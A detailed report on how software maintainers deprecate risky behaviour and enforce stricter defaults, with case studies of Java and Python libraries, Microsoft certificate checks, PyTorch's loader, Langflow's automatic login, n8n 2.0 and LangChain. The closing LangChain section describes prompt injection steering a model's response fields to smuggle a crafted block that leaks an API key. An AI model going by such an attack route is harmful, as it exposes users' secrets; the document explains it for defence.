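Maintainers can give users time to adapt to a breaking change by announcing it several releases ahead. This helps only if users act on the announcement. Researchers have checked whether users do by tracking the code of projects that call deprecated functions.

### How Java developers respond to deprecation

In *On the reaction to deprecation of clients of 4 + 1 popular Java APIs*, Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2017) followed 25,357 active Java projects that used at least one of five popular libraries. Most projects never called a deprecated function, and most of those that did stayed on one version of the library. The researchers therefore focused on projects that had upgraded to a version that deprecated a function the project used.

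In that group, 71% of the projects that used EasyMock, a testing tool, changed or removed at least one deprecated call. The share was 65% for Guava, 32% for Spring and 31% for Hibernate. Only 16% to 22% of the projects dealt with every call. The groups are small, and Spring's contains only about 30 projects. (The maintainers of the fifth library, Guice, removed functions without deprecating them first.)

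Developers who reacted to a deprecation did so quickly, with a median delay of 25 days for EasyMock and zero for the other three libraries. The researchers checked 20 same-day reactions and found that in each case the developers had just upgraded the library and noticed the warning. But these delays are measured from when the deprecation became visible to the project. Projects that upgraded took a median of 63 to 909 days to do so, depending on the library, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone sees the warning.

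*To react, or not to react* (Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli, 2019) extended earlier work to 50 libraries and 297,254 projects. Developers left 88% of the 165,216 uses of deprecated functions unchanged. Of the 9,317 projects with such uses, only 407 (about 4%) dealt with all of them. Seven projects switched to the recommended replacement, while 193 went back to an older version of the library. Deprecating a risky function can therefore push some users onto a release that lacks later patches.

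The automated count may be too pessimistic. The researchers also tracked 380 uses by hand and found that developers left 76% unchanged and followed the recommendation in 3%, compared with 0.02% in the automated count. But all the recommended replacements in the manual sample came from two projects.

### What makes developers act

Documenting a replacement doesn't seem to be enough to get developers to stop using a deprecated function, since every ignored function in the manual sample had a documented replacement. The quality of the replacement may matter more. Of the 79 developers who answered Sawant and colleagues' survey, 53% said they often ignored a deprecation for lack of a suitable alternative, and about half said adapting was too expensive.

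The threat of removal made little difference. The maintainers of Spring, Hibernate, EasyMock and the database library MyBatis regularly removed deprecated functions, yet developers ignored more than 80% of the uses of deprecated functions in their code, probably because projects that stay on an old version are unaffected by the removal.

There is too little evidence to tell whether removal dates help. Guava's deprecation messages sometimes gave a date or version for the removal, and its users reacted about twice as often as Hibernate's, whose messages named a replacement but usually gave no reason. But EasyMock's users reacted slightly more often than Guava's, and the libraries differ in many other ways.

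More than 60% of the surveyed developers said they would react if the reason for the deprecation was important, and 69% said they always used the recommended replacement. The first finding suggests that maintainers should tell developers when the reason is security, although what developers do can differ widely from what they report.

The *White Paper* (2026) from Deprecated Library, a project that makes a Python tool for marking old functions, says a good deprecation notice should state what the maintainers are deprecating, since which version, what to use instead and when they will remove it, but its list does not include why they are deprecating it.

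### Python warnings and Android version checks

In Python, the language of many agent frameworks, deprecation notices are easier to miss. *Exploring how deprecated Python library APIs are (not) handled* (2020) studied six libraries and 1,200 GitHub projects and found that maintainers handled deprecation poorly, making it harder for users to adapt. *APIScanner* (2021) attributes part of the difficulty to maintainers marking deprecation inconsistently. Some use a standard marker that tools can detect, while others write their own warning or only a comment.

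Python also hides its standard deprecation warning in many situations, so that people who only run a program don't see messages meant for its developers. In *9th December 2025*, Willison (2025) relayed Python developer Seth Larson's conclusion that this warning doesn't currently work for libraries. Another developer, James Bennett, recommended running tests with an option that displays each warning once. That would help teams with good tests, but many projects have few good tests.

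Some maintainers give no usable notice before an old API stops working. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries, including several that AI developers use heavily, by running the old call against successive releases. In 69% of cases, the call still worked after the release that announced the deprecation. In the other 31%, it had stopped working in that release or an earlier one.

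In August 2025, 77 of the 830 old calls still worked with their original code in place. Another 147 still worked even though the maintainers had deleted the original code, usually because they had kept the old name as an alias. Someone who checks only whether the old code is gone may therefore wrongly conclude that users can no longer call the function.

Developers can also adopt a replacement without giving up the old function. Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, examined 1,000 deprecated parts of Android and 4,336 changes that developers made in response. Developers commonly added a version check, so the app used the new function on recent phones and the old one on older phones. This keeps the app working on both, but older phones remain exposed to any risk in the old function. For 14% of the deprecated parts, Android's documentation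 recommended no replacement.

Language models rewrite such code more accurately when they are told which type of change each task requires. On 156 Android tasks, Mahmud and colleagues found that this raised the number of correct updates from 139 to 147. Easier rewriting should weaken the objection that adapting takes too much work, but a model can't supply a replacement that the maintainers haven't built.

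### Staged enforcement, step by step

Because so few users act on a warning alone, maintainers who want to end a risky behaviour eventually have to enforce the change. They can do this in six steps, each of which depends on having certain evidence first:

| Step | What maintainers should establish first |
|---|---|
| Measure how often people use the risky behaviour | The software can distinguish risky uses from safe ones without blocking either |
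| Warn the people who rely on it | A safer replacement works for the uses they have measured |
| Offer the new behaviour as an early opt-in | It passes their own tests, and users can switch back |
| Change the default | Early adopters have used it through a normal cycle of work, and the remaining failures have known remedies |
| Keep an opt-out setting for a time | Using the setting leaves a visible trace, such as a log entry |
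| Remove the opt-out setting | Few people still use it, and they have another way to do their work |

The provider of a hosted service can count risky uses directly. Maintainers of self-hosted software usually can't, but they can make the software log each risky use on the operator's machine. The operator then learns what would fail under the new default. The maintainers learn this only if operators report it or agree to share statistics, so they often rely on complaints from early adopters and searches of public code.

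Maintainers who set only a date for retiring a feature don't have to measure how much it is still used. The Model Context Protocol does this with its twelve-month rule. A date lets users plan, but it can arrive before they have a working replacement.

### Microsoft: a one-year plan that took 33 months

Microsoft used such local logs when it tightened how Windows networks check certificates, the digital documents that prove the identity of a user or computer. A server called a domain controller matches each certificate to an account. Some matching methods relied on user names or email addresses, which can be reassigned, and flaws in the process let an attacker pose as someone else. Microsoft's *KB5014754* describes the move to "strong" matches, which use identifiers that cannot be reused.

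The first update, on 10 May 2022, put domain controllers into a compatibility mode. They still accepted most weak matches and logged a warning for each one, but rejected a weak match if the certificate was older than the account. Administrators could turn on full enforcement immediately, and Microsoft recommended turning it on if no warnings appeared for a month.

A month without warnings is useful evidence, but a month-long check can miss rare tasks. If a program uses a certificate once every 91 days, a 30-day check starting on a random day has a 33% chance of catching it. An operator who checks an agent's workflows this way should first list the jobs that run quarterly or yearly.

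Microsoft originally planned to enforce strong matching in May 2023. It first moved the date to 14 November 2023. In June 2023 it moved the date again, to 11 February 2025. In September 2024 it added that administrators could return to compatibility mode until an update on 9 September 2025. The default changed 33 months after the first warning instead of the planned 12, and the opt-out setting lasted another seven months.

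The notice doesn't explain the postponements, but some of the delay probably occurred because Microsoft began warning customers before all of them could comply. In May 2022, Hicks (2022) warned in *Certificate-Based Authentication Changes and Always On VPN* that certificates issued through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, lacked the new identifier. Organisations that used them to log in could not switch to enforcement. Hicks expected a fix before the first deadline.

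Microsoft also let administrators loosen the checks in the meantime. For example, they could set domain controllers to accept weakly matched certificates that were older than the accounts they were matched to, and Microsoft suggested a 50-year allowance for anyone who didn't know how long their certificates lasted. Even when the default changed in February 2025, compatibility mode stayed on where an administrator had explicitly chosen it. The notice gives no count of attacks or failed logins, so it doesn't show whether the extra 21 months prevented more harm than they caused.

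### PyTorch: a faster change with no end date for the opt-out

PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running AI models, changed a risky default in about six months. Its function torch.load opens saved model files and used to rely on pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so opening a malicious file could give an attacker control of the user's computer. PyTorch's developers wrote a restricted loader that imports nothing new and accepts only approved object types. Users could turn it on with weights_only=True.

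*BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, describes how PyTorch introduced the change in stages. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4, released in July 2024. In November, the developers changed the default in the daily test builds so that early testers would meet the failures first. Version 2.6 extended the new default to all users in January 2025. PyTorch called the change both an important security improvement and a break in compatibility, but did not raise the major version number.

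Files that contain only a model's numerical weights should load as before. Files that contain a whole model object fail to load unless the developer sets weights_only=False, which restores the old behaviour. For other objects, developers can approve specific types and keep the remaining restrictions, and the error message includes instructions. mikaylagawarecki also pointed developers to a tool that finds calls that don't set weights_only.

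Other projects took much longer to adapt, and some did so by turning the protection off. Lightning, a framework built on PyTorch, adopted PyTorch's new default only in Lightning 2.6. Two downstream projects, including a weather-modelling package from the European weather centre ECMWF, responded in November 2025 by setting weights_only=False, according to code changes linked to Lightning AI's update. This may be reasonable for files that a team made itself, but it gives no protection if someone later loads a stranger's file.

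A user may not know that someone has opted out on their behalf. *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* changed a library in nixpkgs, a large collection of ready-to-install software. The library had stopped working under the new default, so the nixpkgs maintainers edited its code to use the old loader. Anyone who installed it from that collection got a recent PyTorch with the restriction switched off for that loading call. By contrast, onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* moved two of the Microsoft project's own tools to the safe setting in 2026, more than a year after PyTorch changed the default.

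Opting in early also gave developers less protection than promised. A flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code in PyTorch versions before 2.6 even with weights_only=True, so developers who had opted in still needed the patch.

PyTorch's developers have since made a stricter change to a related feature, torch.hub, which downloads models and code from GitHub. By default, it used to run code from unfamiliar sources after only a warning. According to *torch 2.11.0*, it now asks the user to confirm first, and the developers have removed the warning-only option. They have not announced an end date for weights_only=False in torch.load.

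### Why temporary flags stay

An opt-out setting is a feature flag, and research on flags gives some idea of how long temporary ones last. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) summarises a 2016 study by Rahman and colleagues of flags in Google's Chromium browser. According to this summary, developers used flags to release quickly, work together on one shared version of the code and compare versions of a feature, but the flags also added maintenance work. The paper also describes a study of 12 Python projects in which developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks, though some lasted longer than their designers had intended.

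Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced flags through the code history of Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and GitLab, a software development platform. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, but about six release cycles in both, because Kubernetes releases less often. A framework that releases every week might therefore remove a flag within two months, too soon for administrators who upgrade quarterly.

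Kubernetes and GitLab both added feature flags faster than they removed them. By August 2025, Kubernetes had 155 active flags and GitLab had 403. Over the whole period, Kubernetes added 603 flags and removed 448, or 74% as many. Those totals appear to include three reorganisations in which 211 existing flags were counted as both removed and added. Without these, the share falls to about 60%. Eight Kubernetes flags and 25 GitLab flags had already lasted longer than any flag their developers had removed.

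Each feature flag or opt-out setting that stays doubles the number of configurations to test, so ten independent flags give 1,024. Maintainers can find most problems without testing them all. Six well-chosen configurations cover every pair of settings, but they can miss a failure that requires three particular settings at once.

Removing a flag has little visible benefit, and after a few years nobody may remember who owns it. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) cites a study in which companies had dedicated tools for managing flags but neglected clean-up more than any other practice. It also describes an automated tool that helped 200 developers delete 1,381 stale flags, 65% of them without manual changes. Editing the code is therefore often easier than deciding that nobody needs the flag.

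Kubernetes developers decide early when to remove a flag and write the planned removal version next to its definition. Opt-out settings are probably harder to retire than the flags in these studies. Most of those flags control unfinished features, and the developers who manage them will also remove them. In self-hosted software, users control the opt-out setting, and the maintainers can't observe those users.

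### Whether to offer an opt-out setting

Many of the surveyed administrators uninstalled releases, and the 193 Java projects went back to older versions. An opt-out setting lets cautious users turn off a change and keep the rest of the release instead.

The argument against such a setting is that the old risk can continue unnoticed. A version scan shows the installation as fixed, and the person who changed the setting may have left or, as in the PyTorch case, may have been in another organisation.

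An opt-out setting reduces protection only when people who could have adapted to the change use it as a shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users would install a release without the setting and 80% would install one with it. The additional 20% would otherwise have stayed on the old version. If fewer than 20% of all users opt out, more than 60% get the new protection, so the setting improves both patch uptake and protection. If more than 20% opt out, some of them would have accepted the new protection had there been no setting, and fewer users are protected overall.

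Maintainers can discourage people from turning off a protection by making the safer option almost as easy. PyTorch lets developers approve a single object type, which is much safer than turning off the whole restriction with weights_only=False but takes more thought. Maintainers can also log each risky use, as Microsoft does, so that later administrators can see that somebody has loosened the protection.

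An end date limits how long the old risk can last, but users who still rely on the setting then face the original choice again. If they have no replacement by then, they may stop upgrading. Maintainers therefore have good reason to postpone removal for those users, but little reason to keep the setting indefinitely just because nobody has checked who needs it.

Some opt-out settings are easier to check than others. A scanner can test whether a server allows access without a login, which Langflow's opt-out setting permits, but it can't detect which option a program passes to torch.load.

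## Langflow: how a login requirement took several releases to become the default

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Each block does one job, such as calling a model or searching a database, and a connected set of blocks is a flow. Users can write their own blocks in Python. The server runs that code, so anyone who can edit flows can usually run commands on the server.

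Until October 2026, Langflow came with automatic login switched on. The server signed in every visitor as its administrator (the "superuser" in Langflow) without asking for a password. Tenable's *Langflow Unauthenticated Access* describes this default as "effectively unauthenticated remote code execution". Tenable's scanner checks for the problem by requesting an administrator's access token without credentials.

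Automatic login is convenient for one person working on a laptop, but it was also introduced to keep Langflow working as it did before version 0.5, according to *Sign up and Sign in*, an older documentation page. Later documentation warned operators never to expose Langflow directly to the internet and told them to turn automatic login off.

### Versions 1.5 and 1.6: keys for other programs

Other programs can run flows through Langflow's programming interface (API). In June 2025 the developer ogabrielluiz (2025) proposed rejecting API requests without valid credentials, even when automatic login was on. The first draft made no exceptions, but before merging the change on 24 June, ogabrielluiz added an opt-out setting, LANGFLOW_SKIP_AUTH_AUTO_LOGIN, and a log warning that version 1.6 would remove the setting.

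The opt-out setting was on by default. A collaborator asked whether that left Langflow's behaviour unchanged, and it did. A code comment also described the setting backwards, with instructions to turn it off to restore the old behaviour.

Version 1.5, released in July 2025, let operators require API keys but protected only those who changed the default setting. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* for version 1.10 explains that these defaults let people upgrade with "no change in the authentication behavior".

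*Langflow 1.6 released* (Nash, 2025) announced the next version on 2 October 2025. Version 1.6 turned the opt-out setting off by default, so API requests now needed a key, but it didn't remove the setting as promised. According to the release notes, Langflow postponed the removal to "a future release", which would also turn off automatic login.

| Version | Date | Visual editor by default | API requests by default | Opt-out setting for API keys |
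|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | July 2025 | Signs in every visitor | No key needed | Added, on |
| 1.6 | October 2025 | Signs in every visitor | Key needed | Kept, off |
| 1.13 | October 2026 | Password needed | Key needed | Kept, off |

Langflow 1.6 rejected requests from programs that didn't send a key, but this was weak protection while automatic login stayed on. Anyone who could open the visual editor was logged in as the administrator and could create a key.

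Upgrading to Langflow 1.6 made some servers less secure. Versions 1.6.0 to 1.6.3 ignored the .env files in which many people keep their settings. If an operator had turned automatic login off in such a file, the upgrade could turn it back on and give every visitor administrator access. This would not have happened if automatic login had been off by default. The developers fixed the .env problem in 1.6.4.

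The developers also withdrew version 1.7.0 because upgraded servers couldn't find users' flows. Langflow's operators, like the system administrators in Li and colleagues' survey, had recent reasons to distrust upgrades.

### The default password and webhooks

Turning off automatic login didn't always keep strangers out. In version 1.9, if an operator required a login but didn't choose a username and password, the server used "langflow" for both, according to that version's documentation.

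Some operators remained exposed even after they turned automatic login off, as *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, from Horizon3.ai, explains. With automatic login on, Langflow created an administrator account with the default password. Turning automatic login off was supposed to delete that account, but Langflow kept any account with a recorded login, and automatic login itself created such a record in normal use. The server then required a password but still accepted the default one, which anybody could look up. A scanner that only requested an automatic token would probably have found nothing wrong.

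Langflow's documents seem inconsistent about when the default password was removed. The release notes list the removal under version 1.10, which Langflow (2026) announced on 9 June 2026. But in its 22 July announcement of version 1.11, Langflow (2026) also lists the removal as a change to prepare for.

Langflow most likely removed the hard-coded credentials in version 1.10.2. IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), published on 14 July, lists versions up to 1.10.1 as containing them and 1.10.2 as the fix. The release notes cover the whole 1.10 series, which is consistent with a removal in 1.10.2. The 1.11 announcement probably repeated the warning for people upgrading from older versions.

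Webhooks followed a separate schedule. A webhook is a web address that another program calls to start a flow, for example when a customer submits a form. Version 1.7 added a setting that required callers to supply a key, but it was still off by default in 1.9. When the setting was off, Langflow treated every caller as the flow's owner. The setting was on by default in 1.10, but operators could still turn it off.

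In version 1.13.2, the developers removed the opt-out for webhooks. According to Langflow's current documentation, the server still accepts the old setting but ignores it, so a webhook request without the owner's key now fails. Semantic versioning does not allow a breaking change like this in a patch release. Removing the opt-out is the last step of staged enforcement, and the developers haven't yet taken it for API keys.

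### Version 1.13: required login and an urgent patch

Version 1.13 turned automatic login off in Langflow's official Python packages, source archives and Docker images. It was released on 22 October 2026 (Langflow, 2026), about 15 months after version 1.5 and more than a year after the project announced the plan in its 1.6 notes. The project makes the change in a special commit for each release, which suggests the development code still has automatic login on, so people who build Langflow from it may get the old default.

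Six days after the release, IBM disclosed two critical flaws that attackers could exploit without an account. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, that only 1.13.0 fixed them, and that IBM offered no workaround. An operator who needed the patch quickly had to install the release that also changed the login default. That release contained other breaking changes. For example, according to Langflow's release notes, users of two database components need to replace them.

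A backport to the 1.12 series would have let operators install the patch first and prepare for the login change later. They could get a similar result by explicitly turning automatic login on before upgrading, but then they had to remember to turn it off again.

### What an upgraded server may still allow

A configuration file that contains LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true overrides the new default. Someone who added that line years ago, when it only repeated the old default, will still have automatic login after upgrading to 1.13.

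Turning automatic login off also doesn't cancel access the server has already granted. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) reports that versions up to 1.10.0 gave an administrator token valid for 365 days to anyone who requested one. If an attacker had taken a token on 1 July 2026, it could have remained usable for more than eight months after the release of 1.13. Any API keys an intruder created also remain valid.

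An operator who suspects an intrusion therefore has to do more than upgrade. By default, Langflow signs login tokens with its secret key, so replacing that key should invalidate the old tokens. The same key encrypts stored credentials, and Langflow provides a script that re-encrypts them with the new key. The operator must delete unwanted API keys separately.

Cross-origin access is the other default that remains loose. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's responses, but a server can grant exceptions. Langflow grants one to every website and allows requests to include login credentials. Its documentation calls this a risk in production and tells operators to list the sites they trust.

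This setting was especially dangerous when combined with automatic login. IBM warned that any website a user visited could have stolen an administrator token from their Langflow server. As with the OpenClaw flaw, accepting connections only from the user's own computer would in principle not have prevented this. Requiring a login stops the server from issuing a token to anyone who asks. Under Langflow's new default cookie setting, browsers also leave its login cookies out of most background requests from other sites, which reduces the remaining risk.

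LANGFLOW_SKIP_AUTH_AUTO_LOGIN also still exists. If an operator turns on both this setting and automatic login, API requests without credentials run as the administrator. Langflow was supposed to remove the setting in version 1.6, which was released more than a year ago. The documentation for both the current and next versions still says it will be removed in "a future release".

### How the change locks people out

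The new default can lock operators out of their own work. A server that used automatic login has an administrator account that owns all the flows, but its operator may never have needed to know the password. Before upgrading, the operator is supposed to:

1. back up the database and configuration folder;
2. find the existing account and give it a strong password through the API;
3. put that account's name and password in the configuration and turn automatic login off;
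4. start the new version and check that the flows are there.

An operator who skips these steps will find that version 1.13 won't start without an administrator password in its configuration. Adding one gets the server running but doesn't replace the unknown password on the existing account, so the flows are still in the database but the operator can't reach them. Creating a second administrator doesn't help, because the flows belong to the first.

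Removing the default password probably made this problem more common. Operators could previously sign in with "langflow", but Langflow now generates a random password for accounts that use automatic login and doesn't show it to anyone. The documentation implies that version 1.13 replaces the old "langflow" password with the configured one. If so, an operator who upgrades directly from 1.9 to 1.13 may be able to sign in, while one who promptly installed the July fix is locked out.

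To recover, the operator must stop the server, turn automatic login back on and restart. They then request an administrator token without a password, look up the account and use the token to set a new password. They turn automatic login off, restart again and sign in. The documentation tells operators to allow only trusted local access while automatic login is on. If the server is open to the internet during that time, a stranger could also get a token, which would keep working after the operator turned automatic login off.

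Operators may also be tempted to stop halfway, because turning on automatic login makes their flows available again and the remaining steps restore only the protection.

The login requirement also affects existing files and scripts. Files that agents shared under automatic login stay on disk, but Langflow doesn't move them into the private workspace a user gets after signing in. A command that created API keys no longer works when login is required, so scripts that use it need rewriting. None of this destroys data, and a prepared operator can avoid most of the disruption. Langflow doesn't publish how many people the change locked out.

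### Which attacks depended on automatic login

By late August 2026, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities contained six Langflow flaws, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). At least one of them, CVE-2026-9198, depended on automatic login. IBM disclosed it on 2 July in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026).

The attacker first asked the server for an administrator token, which automatic login provided, and then used it to submit code to a feature that checks whether users' Python code is valid. The check was supposed to be harmless, but Python evaluates parts of a function, such as its default values, as soon as the function is defined. During the check, the server would run any commands an attacker had put in those parts.

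CISA added the flaw to its catalogue about a month later, according to *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026), published on 5 August. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* also warned of reported attacks. A CISA listing confirms that someone has exploited the flaw but doesn't show how many servers they broke into.

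Attackers had used the same code-checking feature before. In versions before 1.3.0, it ran code without requiring a login, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) records that CISA listed that flaw on 5 May 2025. By 2026, attackers needed a token to reach the feature, so the developers had evidently put it behind a login. But the login protected very little on a server with default settings, because any visitor could get a token.

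IBM names 1.10.1 as the version that fixes both CVE-2026-9198 and the flaw that gave out year-long tokens, but its bulletins don't describe the change. Automatic login was still on by default in that version. Even in 1.13, the recovery procedure relies on the server giving out an administrator token without a password when automatic login is on. A server could therefore pass a version check while still giving every visitor administrator access, which Tenable's test would detect.

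If version 1.6 had required a login in October 2025, new installations would have had that protection for nine months before IBM disclosed CVE-2026-9198. Existing servers would have needed to upgrade, and about 98% would have done so by then at the 46-day half-life estimated for n8n. That estimate is surely too optimistic, and some operators would have turned automatic login back on. Even so, the delay probably left many servers open to an attack that a login would have stopped.

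A required login would not have stopped every attack. Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-33017 without logging in if the server had a public flow, and they tried to do so within 20 hours of its advisory. Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists such a flow and knowledge of its identifier as the main conditions. Automatic login could have made the attack easier, because a visitor logged in as an administrator could presumably create a public flow.

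CrowdSec also saw attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33497 from 275 IP addresses between 19 and 31 August 2026. That flaw let attackers read the key that signs login tokens, so they could forge a login even where Langflow required one. Another flaw, CVE-2025-34291, relied on the loose cross-origin settings. VPNCentral's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* dates its addition to CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities to 21 May 2026. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which attackers could also exploit without an account, but its connection to automatic login is unclear.

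Servers that required a login also had flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2570* (2026) describes a missing check that let any signed-in user read, change or delete other users' flows. This was serious on a shared server, but automatic login gave every visitor the same power.

### Decisions on record and possible motives

According to the documents, the developers added the opt-out setting for backward compatibility, after first writing a stricter rule. The documents contain no explanation of why version 1.6 kept the setting or why automatic login stayed on for another year.

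Concern about breaking users' work probably explains part of the delay, and the lock-outs show that the concern was justified. But the developers were willing to break some workflows with other changes during the same period, sometimes for reasons unrelated to security. In version 1.9.3, a patch release, they turned on a protection that could stop flows from reaching internal services. In version 1.12, they stopped installing many components by default, so flows that use them don't run until the operator installs the missing packages.

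The attacks may have hastened the final change, since version 1.13 came out 79 days after CISA listed CVE-2026-9198. But they can't have been the original reason for it, because the developers had announced the plan in the 1.6 notes, long before anyone disclosed that flaw. The extra time may have gone into the upgrade and recovery procedures, though nothing in the release notes confirms this.

It's also unclear when the people planning releases learned of the danger. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) shows that IBM reserved the CVE for the token flaw on 20 May 2026. Version 1.10 came out 20 days later with the flaw still in it. This suggests someone at IBM knew about the flaw before the release, but organisations can reserve identifiers before assigning them to particular flaws. Even if IBM's security staff knew, the Langflow developers may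 not have had a tested fix ready in time.

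## n8n and LangChain: stricter defaults in a major release and in a security patch

Langflow's developers introduced one stricter default over several releases. n8n's developers saved several stricter defaults for a new major version and introduced them all at once, while LangChain's maintainers put several into a single patch-level release alongside an urgent fix.

### Why n8n's changes waited for version 2.0

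n8n released version 1.0 in July 2023 and version 2.0 in December 2025, first as a beta on the 8th and then as a stable release on the 15th. Because the company follows semantic versioning, the breaking security improvements, reliability fixes and removals it had been collecting since 1.0 all had to wait.

If these changes became ready at an even rate over the 29 months, they waited about 14.5 months on average. n8n now plans one or two major versions a year, which would cut the average wait to between three and six months.

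### What version 2.0 restricts

An n8n workflow is a chain of nodes that each do one job. The Code node runs the user's own JavaScript or Python. In version 2.0, this code runs in a task runner, a separate process with limited access to the rest of n8n. In 1.x, operators had to enable task runners themselves.

n8n also blocked the Code node by default from reading environment variables, the settings a program receives from the operating system when it starts. Operators often keep passwords and keys there, and anyone who could edit a workflow had been able to write code to read them. n8n disabled two other nodes by default: Execute Command, which runs any command on the server, and Local File Trigger, which starts a workflow when a file changes.

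n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* gives a way to loosen each restriction. For three of them, it also gives a setting for testing the new behaviour before the upgrade:

| Change in 2.0 | How to loosen it | Early test on 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| The Code node uses a task runner | N8N_RUNNERS_INSECURE_MODE=true turns off the runner's security measures | N8N_RUNNERS_ENABLED=true |
| The Code node can't read environment variables | N8N_BLOCK_ENV_ACCESS_IN_NODE=false | None suggested |
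| Execute Command and Local File Trigger are off | Remove them from the list in NODES_EXCLUDE | None suggested |
| File nodes can reach only one folder, ~/.n8n-files | Name another folder in N8N_RESTRICT_FILE_ACCESS_TO | None suggested |
| Addresses that receive users back from a login at another service (OAuth callbacks) require an n8n login | N8N_SKIP_AUTH_ON_OAUTH_CALLBACK=true | The same setting, as false |
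| Only the file's owner may read n8n's configuration file | N8N_ENFORCE_SETTINGS_FILE_PERMISSIONS=false | The same setting, as true |
| The Git node rejects bare repositories, which have no working copy of their files | N8N_GIT_NODE_DISABLE_BARE_REPOS=false | None suggested |

Several of the other settings seem to have existed on 1.x too, since n8n describes the change as a new default value. An operator who knew about them could probably have applied most of the hardening early.

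The opt-out settings apply to the whole server. If one old workflow needs an environment variable, the operator must allow access for every Code node. To restore a disabled node, n8n suggests either removing it from the exclusion list or setting NODES_EXCLUDE="[]", which enables every node. An operator who copies the empty list to restore file triggers also enables command execution.

Insecure mode is the broadest of these settings. Task runners block the JavaScript features that turn text into code, and the function $evaluateExpression() depended on them. In 2.0, the function either fails with an error or returns an empty value, which may let a workflow continue with missing data. n8n recommends rewriting the code or moving the calculation to another node. Insecure mode restores the function but also turns off the runner's protection for all other code. n8n calls it a temporary workaround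 but gives no end date for it or any other opt-out setting.

Version 2.0 also contained breaking changes unrelated to security. For example, n8n stopped supporting MySQL and MariaDB for storing its own data, after deprecating them in 1.0. Operators still using either database had to move their data before upgrading to the version with the stricter defaults.

### The migration report and the end of 1.x

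n8n built a tool, the Migration Report, that checks an installation for anything 2.0 would break. It separates problems in individual workflows from problems in the server's configuration, and ranks them by severity. A general deprecation notice leaves operators to work out whether it concerns them, whereas this report lists the workflows they need to fix.

Only administrators of the whole installation can see the report, and only on recent versions. n8n's announcement lists the first version with the report as 1.119.0 in one place and 1.121.0 in another. Version 1.121.0 came out on 18 November. If that was the first, operators had at most 27 days to use the report before 2.0 became the stable release.

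Operators didn't have to upgrade that day, because n8n promised security and bug fixes for 1.x for another three months. Three months is still a short time for a migration. At the 46-day half-life estimated earlier for n8n, about 26% of servers would still be on 1.x after 90 days. The real share was probably higher, because that estimate came from an update within 1.x, which required much less preparation.

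Staying on 1.x also carried a known risk, because one of the critical flaws Rapid7 listed in January had no fix before version 2.0.

### February 2026: an escape from the task runner

On 25 February 2026, ten weeks after the stable release, a critical flaw in n8n's new isolation came to light. OSV's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) describes how an attacker whose account had permission to create or edit workflows could run code outside the JavaScript task runner. n8n fixed it in versions 2.10.1 and 2.9.3 and backported the fix to 1.x in version 1.123.22.

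If the three months of support began with the stable release, the backport came 18 days before support ended. Operators who hadn't finished migrating could install this patch without accepting any of the breaking changes in 2.0, an option Langflow's operators didn't have in October.

The possible damage depended on where the runner was. In internal mode, the default, n8n starts the runner on its own machine, so escaped code could take over the n8n host and any credentials it held. In external mode, the runner is separate, for example in its own container. Escaped code might then interfere with other tasks on that runner, but OSV doesn't list a takeover of the n8n host as a consequence. OSV recommends external mode to limit the damage until the operator can install the patch.

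n8n itself suggests external mode for additional security. It doesn't explain why internal mode is the default, but convenience is a likely reason. With Docker, external mode requires a second image, which n8n separated from the main one in 2.0, so requiring it for everybody would have broken many more upgrades. Operators who use Python in Code nodes have to set up external mode anyway. Those who write only JavaScript get the weaker isolation unless they choose otherwise.

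On 1.x, the flaw affected only servers with task runners turned on, so the operators who needed the patch were those who had followed n8n's advice to test the new protection. Developers who opted in early to PyTorch's restricted loader had a similar experience. Servers without runners weren't necessarily safer, because user-written code on them lacked the isolation that runners were meant to add.

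n8n also recommends pinning the software to a specific version and gives 2.0.0 as its example. An operator who did that and never changed the pin would still have the flaw.

### LangChain: how user data could pass for a saved object

LangChain's dumps() function saves objects, such as messages and prompts, as text. The load() and loads() functions rebuild the items marked with the reserved key "lc".

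Suppose a chatbot stored extra details with each message, and an attacker inserted a block of data into those details with the "lc" key, the type "secret" and the name OPENAI_API_KEY. LangChain's saving function should have marked the block as ordinary data, but because of the flaw CVE-2025-68664, it copied the block unchanged. On loading, LangChain treated the block as one it had created, looked up the name among the environment variables and replaced the block with the actual API key. If the chatbot then displayed or sent out the stored details, the attacker got the API key.

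An attacker could also deliver the block indirectly, through a model's response. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, describes certain response fields as the most common route, because prompt injection can influence what the model puts there. The advisory lists 12 risky uses. In some of them, such as an older way of streaming results, LangChain saved and loaded the data internally, so developers could be exposed without calling load() themselves.

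The patch wraps any ordinary data that contains an "lc" key in a special marker when LangChain saves it. The loading function removes the marker and returns the contents as plain data.

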